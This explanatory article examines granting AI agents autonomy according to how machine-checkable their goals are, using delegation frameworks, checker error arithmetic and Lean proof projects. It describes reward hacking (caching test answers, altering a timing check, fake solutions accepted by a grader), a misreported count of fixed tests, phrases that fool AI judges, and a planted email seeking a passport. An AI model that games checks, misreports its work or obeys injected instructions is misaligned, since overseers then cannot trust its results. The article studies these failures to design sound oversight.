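# Granting AI agents autonomy in proportion to how checkable their goals are

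## The principle, and what makes a goal checkable

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, running programs, searching the web and sending messages. An agent can work for hours without a person, and one organisation may run many at a time, so nobody can read everything they do. Somebody still has to decide how much an agent may do before a person looks at its work. Some researchers and engineers think an agent should work alone to the extent that a machine can tell whether it has succeeded. An agent that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to verify step by step would need little supervision, while an agent that drafts a company's strategy would need a lot.

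The reasoning is partly economic. Human review is expensive, while running a program that checks finished work costs very little. A *checkable goal* is one whose success a machine can determine cheaply and reliably from the finished work. This definition doesn't settle how much freedom such a goal justifies, and the principle has three versions that make quite different predictions.

### Three versions of the principle

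The strongest version of the principle is that a checkable goal is enough for autonomy, so nobody needs to watch how an agent works if a machine can decide whether it succeeded. One clear case in which the result passed but the agent did serious damage on the way would refute this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on agents in digital and physical settings, proposes a more demanding standard called "justified delegation". The system must show competence, stay within a bounded authorisation, provide evidence of outcomes and side effects, and return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. A checker of finished work provides evidence of outcomes and some evidence of competence, but it doesn't help with side effects, authorisation or returning to a safe state.

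One can also require a checkable goal before letting an agent work unsupervised. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) comes close to this position, predicting that as agents grow more capable, the autonomy that financial firms grant them will level off at a ceiling set by verifiability, with a lower ceiling where the stakes are higher. Verifiability there means the firm's ability to substantiate what its agent did, which is broader than a pass or fail on the result. Current advice to software teams is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement. According to *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic tell practitioners to start with the simplest solution and to reserve agents for open-ended tasks. Those tasks are often the hardest to write a checker for.

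The modest version of the principle is only that more checkability should bring more autonomy, other things equal. It allows for exceptions, since the stakes, the agent's access, or how far the effects of its actions can be undone may outweigh the quality of the check. Google DeepMind's delegation framework, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), similarly treats verifiability as one of several characteristics of a task. It is difficult to hold other things equal because goals that a machine can check also tend to be goals that an agent can pursue inside a closed computer system. A good record on them may therefore be due as much to the agent's confinement as to the checking.

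### Autonomy as the role left to the user

"Autonomy" has at least two meanings in this literature. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats it as a capability, measured by the most complex task an agent can complete from end to end above a set success rate. In the principle, autonomy means how much an agent is permitted to do before a person approves, corrects or reviews its work.

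*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only operate a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy.

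Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they run the same agent through all five with the same request, from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user.

| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do |
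|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search queries; summarises a report on request | Plans and directs the whole inquiry |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of it | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the inquiry, asking for direction along the way | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| Approver | Chooses sources, data and methods; asks only when stuck, when it needs a password or before a consequential step | Approves or refuses |
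| Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and figures | Reads the activity log; can press an emergency off-switch |

The principle matters most in the last two rows, where a program's check might replace a person's approval. That approval is itself an imperfect standard. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping, in which a user who has stopped paying attention approves things without considering them. They also think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They find it easier to justify in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. A sandbox limits the harm from a failure whether or not anyone can detect the failure, so it is a reason for autonomy separate from checkability.

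### From intention to verdict

A machine cannot check work against what a person has in mind. The person first has to turn the intention into a specification, a written statement of what counts as success, in words, tests, a score or a formal language. A checker, which may be an ordinary program or another AI model, then decides whether the work meets the specification and returns a verdict. (Many papers call the checker a verifier or a grader.)

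Suppose a company wants the search page of its online shop to load faster. Its engineers specify that all existing tests must pass and that the page must load within 200 milliseconds on a test machine. A program runs the tests, times the page and reports a pass or a fail. The arrangement can go wrong in three places.

The specification may be wrong. If no test requires the prices on the page to be current, an agent can meet the target by showing yesterday's prices from a stored copy. The checker has worked as its makers intended, but customers see wrong prices. Such a gap between the specification and what the person wanted is called a *misspecification*.

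The checker may also err. For example, the timing program might stop its clock before the slowest part of the page has loaded, and so pass a slow page. A *false accept* occurs when a checker passes work that does not do what the person wanted, whether because of its own error or a misspecification. Checkers can also reject good work, which wastes effort but lets nothing bad through.

The harm may also fall outside what anyone checks. Suppose the agent speeds up the page by deleting a log that the company's fraud team relies on. The page is fast, the prices are right, and every test passes, so the verdict is correct about everything that was checked. The lost log is a *side effect*, a consequence of the work that the check does not cover, so a better timing program would not have caught it.

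*Reward hacking* means passing a check in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The agent in the example might save ready-made answers to the exact searches in the tests, or alter the timing program. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Anything that reliably passes the check earns the reward, including a trick. An honest mistake may slip through by chance, but an agent becomes more likely to find a checker's gaps the more it searches or trains against that checker.

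The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests spares a reviewer from reading code line by line.

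Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree as well as passed or failed. His "verifier's law" is that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to the task's verifiability. This law is about what AI will learn to do, and it doesn't follow that an agent should do those things unsupervised. For example, Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A visitor can see that the photographs load but can't see whether the site stores passwords safely, which is also part of working properly.

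### How much accepted work is wrong

Even where the specification is sound, the reliability of a checker is easy to misjudge. Take an agent that is right with probability q. The checker passes a share t of its right work and a share a of its wrong work. Out of everything the agent produces, the checker then accepts qt that is right and (1 − q)a that is wrong, so the share of accepted work that is wrong is

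(1 − q)a / ((1 − q)a + qt).

Suppose a good checker passes 98% of right attempts (t = 0.98) and 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05). If an agent makes 1,000 attempts at an easy kind of task, where q = 0.9, then 882 of its 900 right attempts pass, along with 5 of its 100 wrong ones, and about 0.6% of the accepted work is wrong. If the same agent makes 1,000 attempts at a hard kind of task, where q = 0.1, the checker's error rates stay the same, but only 98 right attempts pass, along with 45 wrong ones, and about 31% of the accepted work is wrong.

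If the agent learns to fool the checker, so that half of its wrong work passes (a = 0.5), then 450 wrong attempts pass along with the 98 right ones, and about 82% of the work that passes is wrong. A rate that high is plausible for checkers that are themselves language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could get past some of them most of the time.

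Rearranging the formula gives the standard a checker has to meet. To keep wrong work below 1% of what it accepts, a checker can pass almost 9% of wrong attempts when q = 0.9, but only about 0.11% when q = 0.1. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes the same problem in automated discovery, where a system generates candidates, keeps those that a verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid ones become rare among the candidates, and a verifier with a fixed false-accept rate eventually accepts more errors than valid discoveries. The paper calls this the contamination trap.

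Retrying does not solve this problem. With q = 0.1, a single attempt yields accepted, correct work 9.8% of the time. An agent that can resubmit without limit until something passes raises that to at most about 69%, because the other 31% of tasks end with the checker accepting a wrong answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result for independent attempts at a task and calls the limit a precision ceiling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the same limit for repeated sampling.

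When faults are rare, however, most of a checker's flags can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. A person who had to investigate every flag would soon stop doing so.

So far t and a have stayed fixed while the task changed, but in practice they change too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. The judges recognised right answers less often on hard problems, so t falls where q is already low. In the example above, a drop in t from 0.98 to 0.6 would raise the wrong share on the hard task from 31% to 43%. The judges' success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear link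 with difficulty, but it did depend on which model had produced the answer, with strong models' errors harder to detect than weak models' errors.

Iyengar finds the same pattern with fixed software tests, where *a* rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Nobody had trained these models to deceive the tests. The rise is probably because better programmers make subtler mistakes, while a short list of tests is best at catching crude ones. A stronger agent therefore has two opposing effects in the formula, since it is right more often but its remaining errors pass more easily. Measurement is needed to tell which effect is larger, and Iyengar concludes that the checker must be measured again whenever the model producing the work changes.

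A checker's reliability can therefore be stated only for a particular task and agent. A checker that was reliable on last year's agent and routine work may deserve much less trust with a new agent on a hard problem. If "right" in the formula means what the person wanted, then *a* reflects misspecification as well as the checker's errors. The formula accounts for side effects only if someone counts a result with a harmful side effect as wrong, which a checker that examines only the result cannot do.

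### Older answers to the same question

Employers faced this choice long before AI. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a company that distributed spare parts. Its purchasing department, with a staff of 22, bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses needed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers. Purchasers could compare prices through competing bids, and their supervisor could check each decision by a simple measure, cost. A warehouse foreman had no such measure and spent the day watching people work.

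Ouchi generalises from this to two things an organisation can measure, its workers' output and their behaviour, and illustrates the combinations with four workplaces. In a tin-can factory, the process is so well understood that managers can ensure good cans by checking each step. A fashion boutique is the most persuasive example of the principle. Nobody can write down the steps that make a successful buyer, but sales, markdowns and profit margins show who is successful, so the owner controls by results.

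The other two workplaces are harder to reconcile with the principle. The Apollo moon programme's output was easy to measure, since the capsule either returned or did not. Hundreds of ground controllers still watched every step, because even one failure was unacceptable. This counts against the claim that checkability is enough, since even a perfect check can't replace supervision if it comes after an irreversible loss. In a corporate research laboratory, neither behaviour nor output is a workable measure, because no rules of behaviour lead to a breakthrough and the worth of a discovery may take decades to appear. Such laboratories still give scientists freedom, after selecting them carefully and relying on years of professional training to instil the right values. Their example counts against the claim that checkability is required, at least for people. Ouchi concludes that people must either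 be able to trust each other or monitor each other closely. Where there is little trust, only precise evaluation will do. His framework leaves open whether anyone can have grounds to trust an AI agent as a laboratory trusts its scientists.

Output control has another weakness when only some aspects of the output can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes up the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression in favour of the narrow skills tested. The paper shows when such critics are right. In one of its models, a building contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and care over detail, which she cannot. Attention to either takes him the same effort, and the job is worthless to her without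 some care. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to give it all his attention. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and to divide it as she asks. The best contract therefore pays no bonus, even though she could measure punctuality.

But another model in the same article is an early formal argument for something close to the modest version of the principle. In it, an employer decides which private activities to allow an employee during working hours. The easier it is to measure the employee's performance, the more strongly the employer should reward it and the more private activities she should permit, because the reward keeps the employee's attention on the job. When performance is hard to measure, she should use weak rewards and strict rules, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigidity of bureaucracies. They also recommend giving the easily measured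 tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For AI agents, that would mean delegating the checkable part of a job separately, where the job divides cleanly.

The comparison with employees has limits, since an AI agent has no wage and no private errands. But a model in training shifts towards whatever raises its score, much as the contractor shifts towards whatever earns the bonus, and in both cases the unmeasured part of the job suffers.

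### Five questions for a case

A claim that agents succeeded alone on a checkable goal can leave out that a person stepped in halfway, that the checker covered only part of the job, or that a sandbox made mistakes harmless. Readers can find such omissions by asking five questions.

1. What was the goal, both as the people intended it and as they specified it?
2. What could the checker see: the finished work only, or also the steps and their effects elsewhere?
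3. What freedom did the agents have, in the role left to people and in the systems the agents could reach?
4. What happened?
5. What did the check miss, and did the fault lie in the specification, in the checker or in something that nobody had set out to check?

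## Proposals that make delegation depend on verification

Four papers from 2026 propose procedures for deciding how much freedom to give an agent based on some kind of verification. They differ over what someone must verify and when. The differences are easier to see with an example in which a customer wants an agent to book a flight and three hotel nights for at most 2,000 euros, including fees.

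### Splitting a task until a machine can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* defines verifiability as the relative difficulty and cost of validating a task's outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easy to validate, so a delegator can accept them even from an agent it has no reason to trust. Open-ended research calls for a trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

The paper's main safety rule is *contract-first decomposition*. A delegator, which may be a person or another agent, should hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. For example, "arrange a nice trip" is too vague for a program to check, but a program can confirm that the flight leaves on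 the right day and that the total is below 2,000 euros.

Criticality, reversibility and subjectivity also affect how much freedom the agent gets. Criticality is how severe the consequences would be if the task went wrong. Buying a non-refundable ticket is easy to verify but impossible to undo, so the agent must get explicit confirmation first. Reversibility also determines how the system responds to failure. If a hotel search fails, the system can automatically give the job to another agent, but if an irreversible, high-stakes step fails, it must halt the work or bring in a person. Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference. If the customer wants a hotel with character, somebody has to ask what that means to them and show them some options.

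Some tasks can be delegated without this procedure. Negotiating terms, writing a contract and verifying the result all take time and resources, and for a short, low-stakes task with little uncertainty, such as looking up flight times, that may be more than the task is worth. This exemption counts against the claim that an agent should never work alone without a check, since low stakes can be reason enough to allow it. But the paper also calls for mandatory verification of certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data, so even a two-euro payment would need a check.

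The paper is less consistent about hard tasks. Contract-first decomposition rules out delegation without precise verification, but the definition of verifiability allows trusted agents to do work that is hard to check. The paper would also give agents with good reputations more autonomy and less oversight, though it acknowledges that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A long record of success on checkable work is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with work that is hard to check.

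### Authorising actions by probability

An agent can find the right answer without having the authority to act on it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that correctly identifies a compromised computer but has no permission to delete data. The paper proposes that an organisation write down four "contracts" for a task: what the request means, which sources the agent may rely on, which tools and steps it may use, and who has the authority to approve what.

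The *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that the agent may take without asking. An action *a* falls inside the envelope if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)).

Here σ, ε, π and ι are the conditions that the action satisfies the contracts on meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. The left side is the probability that all four hold, given the contracts and what has happened so far. R(a) is the action's severity, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises.

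Suppose the agent is 99% sure that each condition is met, and the four are independent. The probability that all four are met is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the threshold is 95% for holding a fare and 99% for buying a ticket, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

Armesto and Kolb describe a similar case in which an employee's trip has to change because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It can then hold a seat and draft a notification, as long as the fares it uses are less than 15 minutes old. If the increase is close to the limit, it asks. For an international trip or a larger increase, it must refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing. On the 2,000-euro errand, an agent under similar rules would hold a flight comfortably within budget, ask about one that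 nearly exhausted the budget, and stop if every option exceeded it.

This proposal is mainly about permission, and an action can be inside the envelope even if no machine could judge the finished trip. The difficulty is estimating the probability. When a language model supplies the estimate, overconfidence enlarges the envelope, and Armesto and Kolb accept that such measures can be miscalibrated or gamed. Their paper presents a conceptual framework and no new data. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as examples.

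### Keeping enough evidence to answer for a decision

A bank may have to explain a loan refusal months after an agent made it. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* therefore makes authority depend on the evidence that a firm keeps. If A is the authority given to an agent, ρ(A) the verification which that authority calls for, and V the firm's retained capacity to verify, then the delegation is defensible only while

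V ≥ ρ(A).

The paper calls any shortfall a Verifiability Gap. V depends on whether the firm can faithfully explain why the agent acted and whether it can reconstruct the process that led to the action. The required evidence increases as the agent moves from assisting to recommending, acting with approval, and acting alone. A firm with a shortfall can reduce the agent's authority, keep better records of the agent's reasons, or preserve the exact model, data and settings for a later rerun.

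In the trip example, the rule makes the agent's autonomy depend on what the travel company could show an auditor six months later. If the company keeps only the receipt, it should let the agent recommend a hotel and leave the booking to a person. It has a much better case for letting the agent book if it also keeps the prices the agent saw, the policy in force at the time and a working copy of the model.

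A firm can lose this capacity without doing anything, because an outside provider may replace the model. One experiment in the paper imitated such an update by refitting a simple credit-scoring model on more data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions did. Anyone who had kept only the new model could not have reproduced or explained the original decisions in those 23 cases. The paper concludes that firms should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, its arrangement with other agents or the retained evidence changes materially.

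A reproducible decision is not necessarily a good one. In another experiment, a small language model with its randomness switched off gave identical results every time on 32 real credit applications, but it approved all 32, including 12 that the older credit model had refused. The experiments tested only how reproducibility breaks down, so the predicted ceiling on firms' delegation remains untested.

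### Requiring a proof before each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the most demanding proposal. The agent works in a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through an agreed set of tools. Before each tool use, it must supply a formal proof that the action will not break the contract, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the tool does not run and the agent receives an error message. It can then try again or change its plan.

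The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that a state of affairs *s* satisfies every clause of the contract, and let *v* be the part of the state that the agent can see. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, using it with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state s′. Leaving aside changes that occur while the agent prepares its proof, the agent must show that, for all s and s′,

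[View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)] ⟹ C(s′).

The contract holds regardless of what the agent cannot see or what the tool might do. For instance, to pay for a hotel, the agent must prove that the total stays within 2,000 euros even if the hotel adds the largest fee the model allows. It must also prove that the model covers the action, since an action with no modelled effects would otherwise pass automatically.

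The paper's example is a three-night family trip with the same budget. Hotels need a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the agent may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays its provider a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that it meets the requirement, and the booking fails. A rating then comes back as 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. The agent books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the trick to block these actions. Once the hotel is booked for all three nights and the visa is granted, the agent proves that the job is complete and receives a 300-euro fee without asking the family.

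Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the work for any agent, even a malicious one, and that under seven assumptions this also keeps the outside world safe. They wrote the framework and its proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can verify each step. The assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions, require that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the records match the outside world, that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock, and that the clauses express the protection people want.

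Even here, the contract can rely on a judgement. The hotel ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree to accept its ratings as true. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and a valid proof would then support a bad booking. An agent may also fail to find a proof for a safe action, which leaves the work undone. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find proofs in time, or how the resources the approach needs compare with those of other safeguards.

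### What written contracts change in practice

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports a small experiment on less formal contracts, in which two Claude models worked as coding agents on ten small programming tasks, for a total of 64 runs. In some runs the agent received an ordinary request, like one a competent colleague would write. In others it received an explicit contract setting out the objective, the files and commands it could use, the acceptance criteria and the evidence to return.

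All 64 runs passed tests that the agents had not seen, and no agent changed a file outside its permitted scope, so the tasks were too easy to show whether a contract prevents mistakes. Contracts did make the work easier to review. Three AI reviewers scored each result without knowing which instructions the agent had received. Their average score for sufficient evidence was 4.73 out of 5 with a contract and 3.90 without one. The score was higher with a contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Agents listed the files they had changed, with reasons, in 93% of contract runs and 7% of ordinary ones. They stated known limitations in 80% of contract runs and none of the ordinary ones.

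With the contracts, the models processed 13% more text and took 38% longer to run. The weaker model's evidence improved more than the stronger one's. These results probably overstate the contracts' benefit somewhat, because the reviewers belonged to the same model family as the agents and gave credit for the items specified in the contracts. An agent's account of its own work also needs checking. One agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the error.

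Engineers who use coding agents have arrived at a similar rule. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, advises them to ask of any level of autonomy "what verification makes that level defensible?" An agent that works until it reaches a goal needs a stopping condition that a program can measure, such as a page becoming usable in under a second. Under this rule, rewriting a payment system could justify more autonomy than automating its documentation if the payment system has strong tests, separate reviewing agents and an easy way to restore the old version, and nobody has decided what the documentation should say. Osmani also holds that risk and reversibility limit how much autonomy is justified, so the advice is close to the modest version of the principle.

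### Can every task be split, and do the parts add up?

Contract-first decomposition depends on splitting a task into pieces that a machine can check, which is difficult for some tasks. If a company wants a compelling logo, a program can check the file size, the colours and whether the name is legible on a phone, but a logo that passes all three checks could still be dull. *Intelligent AI Delegation* relies on people to specify what they want and comment on successive attempts, with a panel of human experts or AI agents to settle any disagreement about the result. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an expert in advance. Splitting a task can reduce the amount of judgement it needs, but these proposals still depend at some point on the judgement of a person or a model.

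A result can also be useless even when each of its parts passes a check. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause by booking a flight to Rome and a hotel in Lisbon. One more clause would prevent this, but whoever writes the contract has to anticipate the problem.

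Some requirements on the system as a whole are easy to write. If the agent pays through two different services, a clause can limit the total, and the agent must then prove that each payment keeps the total within that limit. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that guarantees for separate components, such as payments and bookings, still hold in a combined system if using one component causes no change that the other's guarantee rules out. This avoids much repeated work, but it does not establish that the combined contract describes a usable trip.

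The order of the steps and who carries them out can also matter. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, covering its order, its accumulated risk and the separation of duties. Someone with a harmful aim can hide it by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that the intent may become visible only when the results are combined.

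Small error rates also add up. If 1% of accepted pieces are wrong and the errors are independent, a project with 20 pieces has about an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong piece (1 − 0.99²⁰). Similarly, according to *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a firm can verify a chain of agents only as well as the chain's worst-documented handoff, so one missing record can prevent anyone from reconstructing the whole decision.

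A check on the finished whole would catch many of these problems by showing whether the parts add up. But under contract-first decomposition, the delegator splits a task because it has no precise way to verify the whole, so probably nobody knows how to write that check.

### Who checks the contract?

An agent can obey a misspecified contract perfectly. Similarly, a correct mathematical proof may establish a different statement from the one its author intended. In a negotiation, one side may propose clauses that look harmless but favour its own interests. Armesto and Kolb note that an action can be authorised under a bad policy.

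Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to help people review contracts. These "formalizer agents" would turn a client's wishes into precise clauses, explain the clauses in ordinary language and search for unwanted outcomes that still satisfy them. A family might see before signing that their contract allows a flight to Rome with a hotel in Lisbon, and ask for another clause. Nobody has yet shown how reliably such agents would find the important gaps. An agent that misunderstood the family's wishes could write the wrong clause and then fail to look for the case that would reveal the mistake.

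People therefore still have to review the contract, but they can do so once and leave checking the individual actions to a program. Whether this saves effort depends on how often they reuse the contract. A travel agency could carefully review one template and use it for thousands of trips, while a family planning a single holiday would probably find it quicker to approve the flight and hotel themselves.

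## Two teams of agents writing computer-checked proofs

A computer-checked mathematical proof is about as checkable as a goal can be, so the principle should work well here. In September 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported on a team of agents that had written proofs in Lean with very little supervision. Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and independent programs confirmed the result. At DeepMind, a grading program accepted the agents' solutions to all 71 problems, but 34 of those solutions were fake. Lean's core worked correctly both times, and the fault at DeepMind was in the grading program built around it.

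### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file states a theorem in a formal language and then gives a proof. Authors usually write the proof with *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps, and Lean expands the result into a complete chain of logical steps. A small component called the kernel then checks the whole chain. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it. Tactics can therefore be complicated and even faulty without endangering the result, because the kernel rejects wrong steps.

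The kernel shows that a conclusion follows from some assumptions. Someone still has to ask which assumptions and which conclusion.

Proofs in Lean normally rest on three standard axioms, but any file can declare more. An author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Unfinished proofs can contain *sorry*, a placeholder that Lean treats as an axiom. The editor may show a blue check mark beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a *sorry*. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to print the list of axioms behind a theorem and check for any beyond the standard three.

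The security company Trail of Bits showed why this matters in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which presents a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem. The lines exploited a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. By its logical definition, the function returns nothing if the requested position is extremely far into the text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof rely on compiled code, so the two answers together gave a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The editor marked the theorem as checked, and the kernel had made no mistake, but the printed list of axioms included a fourth, which stood for trust in the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days.

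Lean lets a file introduce its own notation, which mathematicians find useful, but a file can also use this to change what a theorem means without changing its text. The manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It also puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

Lean's *Comparator* is a program that checks such proofs. A person states the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file called the challenge, and the agent supplies the same theorem with a proof in a second file. Comparator checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts everything. If the agent has changed the meaning of a symbol, the comparison fails even if the two statements look identical. Comparator can't check whether the person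 stated the theorem they had in mind, so a correct proof of the wrong statement would still pass.

Comparator builds the agent's file inside a sandbox because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. According to The Lean Language Reference, a malicious file could take over the computer that checks it, after which no further check could be trusted.

The kernel can have bugs. Breitner describes a short spike in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them, but he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one unprompted. Lean's developers have responded by encouraging many independently written checkers, hoping that a bug in one will not be in the others. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, con-leche.

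On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds, none of which required anyone to read the 17 million lines. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library.

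### Anthropic's agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to translate it into a form that a computer can check, and they expected this to take years. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had done it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

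People specified the goal in a single line of Lean and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, but nobody approved individual steps. On Feng and colleagues' scale, his role was somewhere between consultant and observer.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. One agent could split a hard statement, and others could prove the pieces at the same time. The agents wrote these intermediate statements, and some were false. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and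 another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

A false lemma could not have entered the final proof, because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove it. But it could have wasted days of work, so the agents' review of one another mostly saved effort.

Late on the eleventh day, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved. One agent told the project's readers that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each piece separately, assuming the statements it relied on, so nobody had yet confirmed that the pieces formed a complete proof. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. That build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a *sorry* or an extra axiom. Comparator then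 confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second kernel, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof.

Most delegated work lacks such a final check. Here the whole proof was as checkable as its parts, so the agents could split it however they liked, and any gap between the pieces would have shown up at the end. The final check takes a lot of computation, almost six hours on 96 processor cores for a clean build, but that is little compared with 11 days of work by dozens of agents.

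The check did not cover the quality of the proof as a piece of mathematics. Claude assessed the work about two weeks later and was blunt about its faults. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another proof file word for word. One update of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the proof files, and most of those needed individual repair. The proof would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, and several of the major theorems along the way appear only in the restricted form needed for Fermat's theorem.

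None of this matters if the aim was to establish that the theorem follows from the axioms, but the specification left out most of what would be needed for a library that mathematicians can read, reuse and maintain. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem at Imperial College London, was more positive about reuse, and said that such AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

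### A thousand agents, still in sandboxes

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This time no researcher steered them and they did not use Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and submitted proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

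The agents also started with much more than the first team had. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), along with a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions used in the statements, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The speed of the rerun therefore overstates how much better the agents had become at working alone, since the first run had already found a proof. Supplying the definitions also made the milestones easier to check. For example, a program can't usefully verify a theorem about modular curves if the agent can decide what counts as a modular curve.

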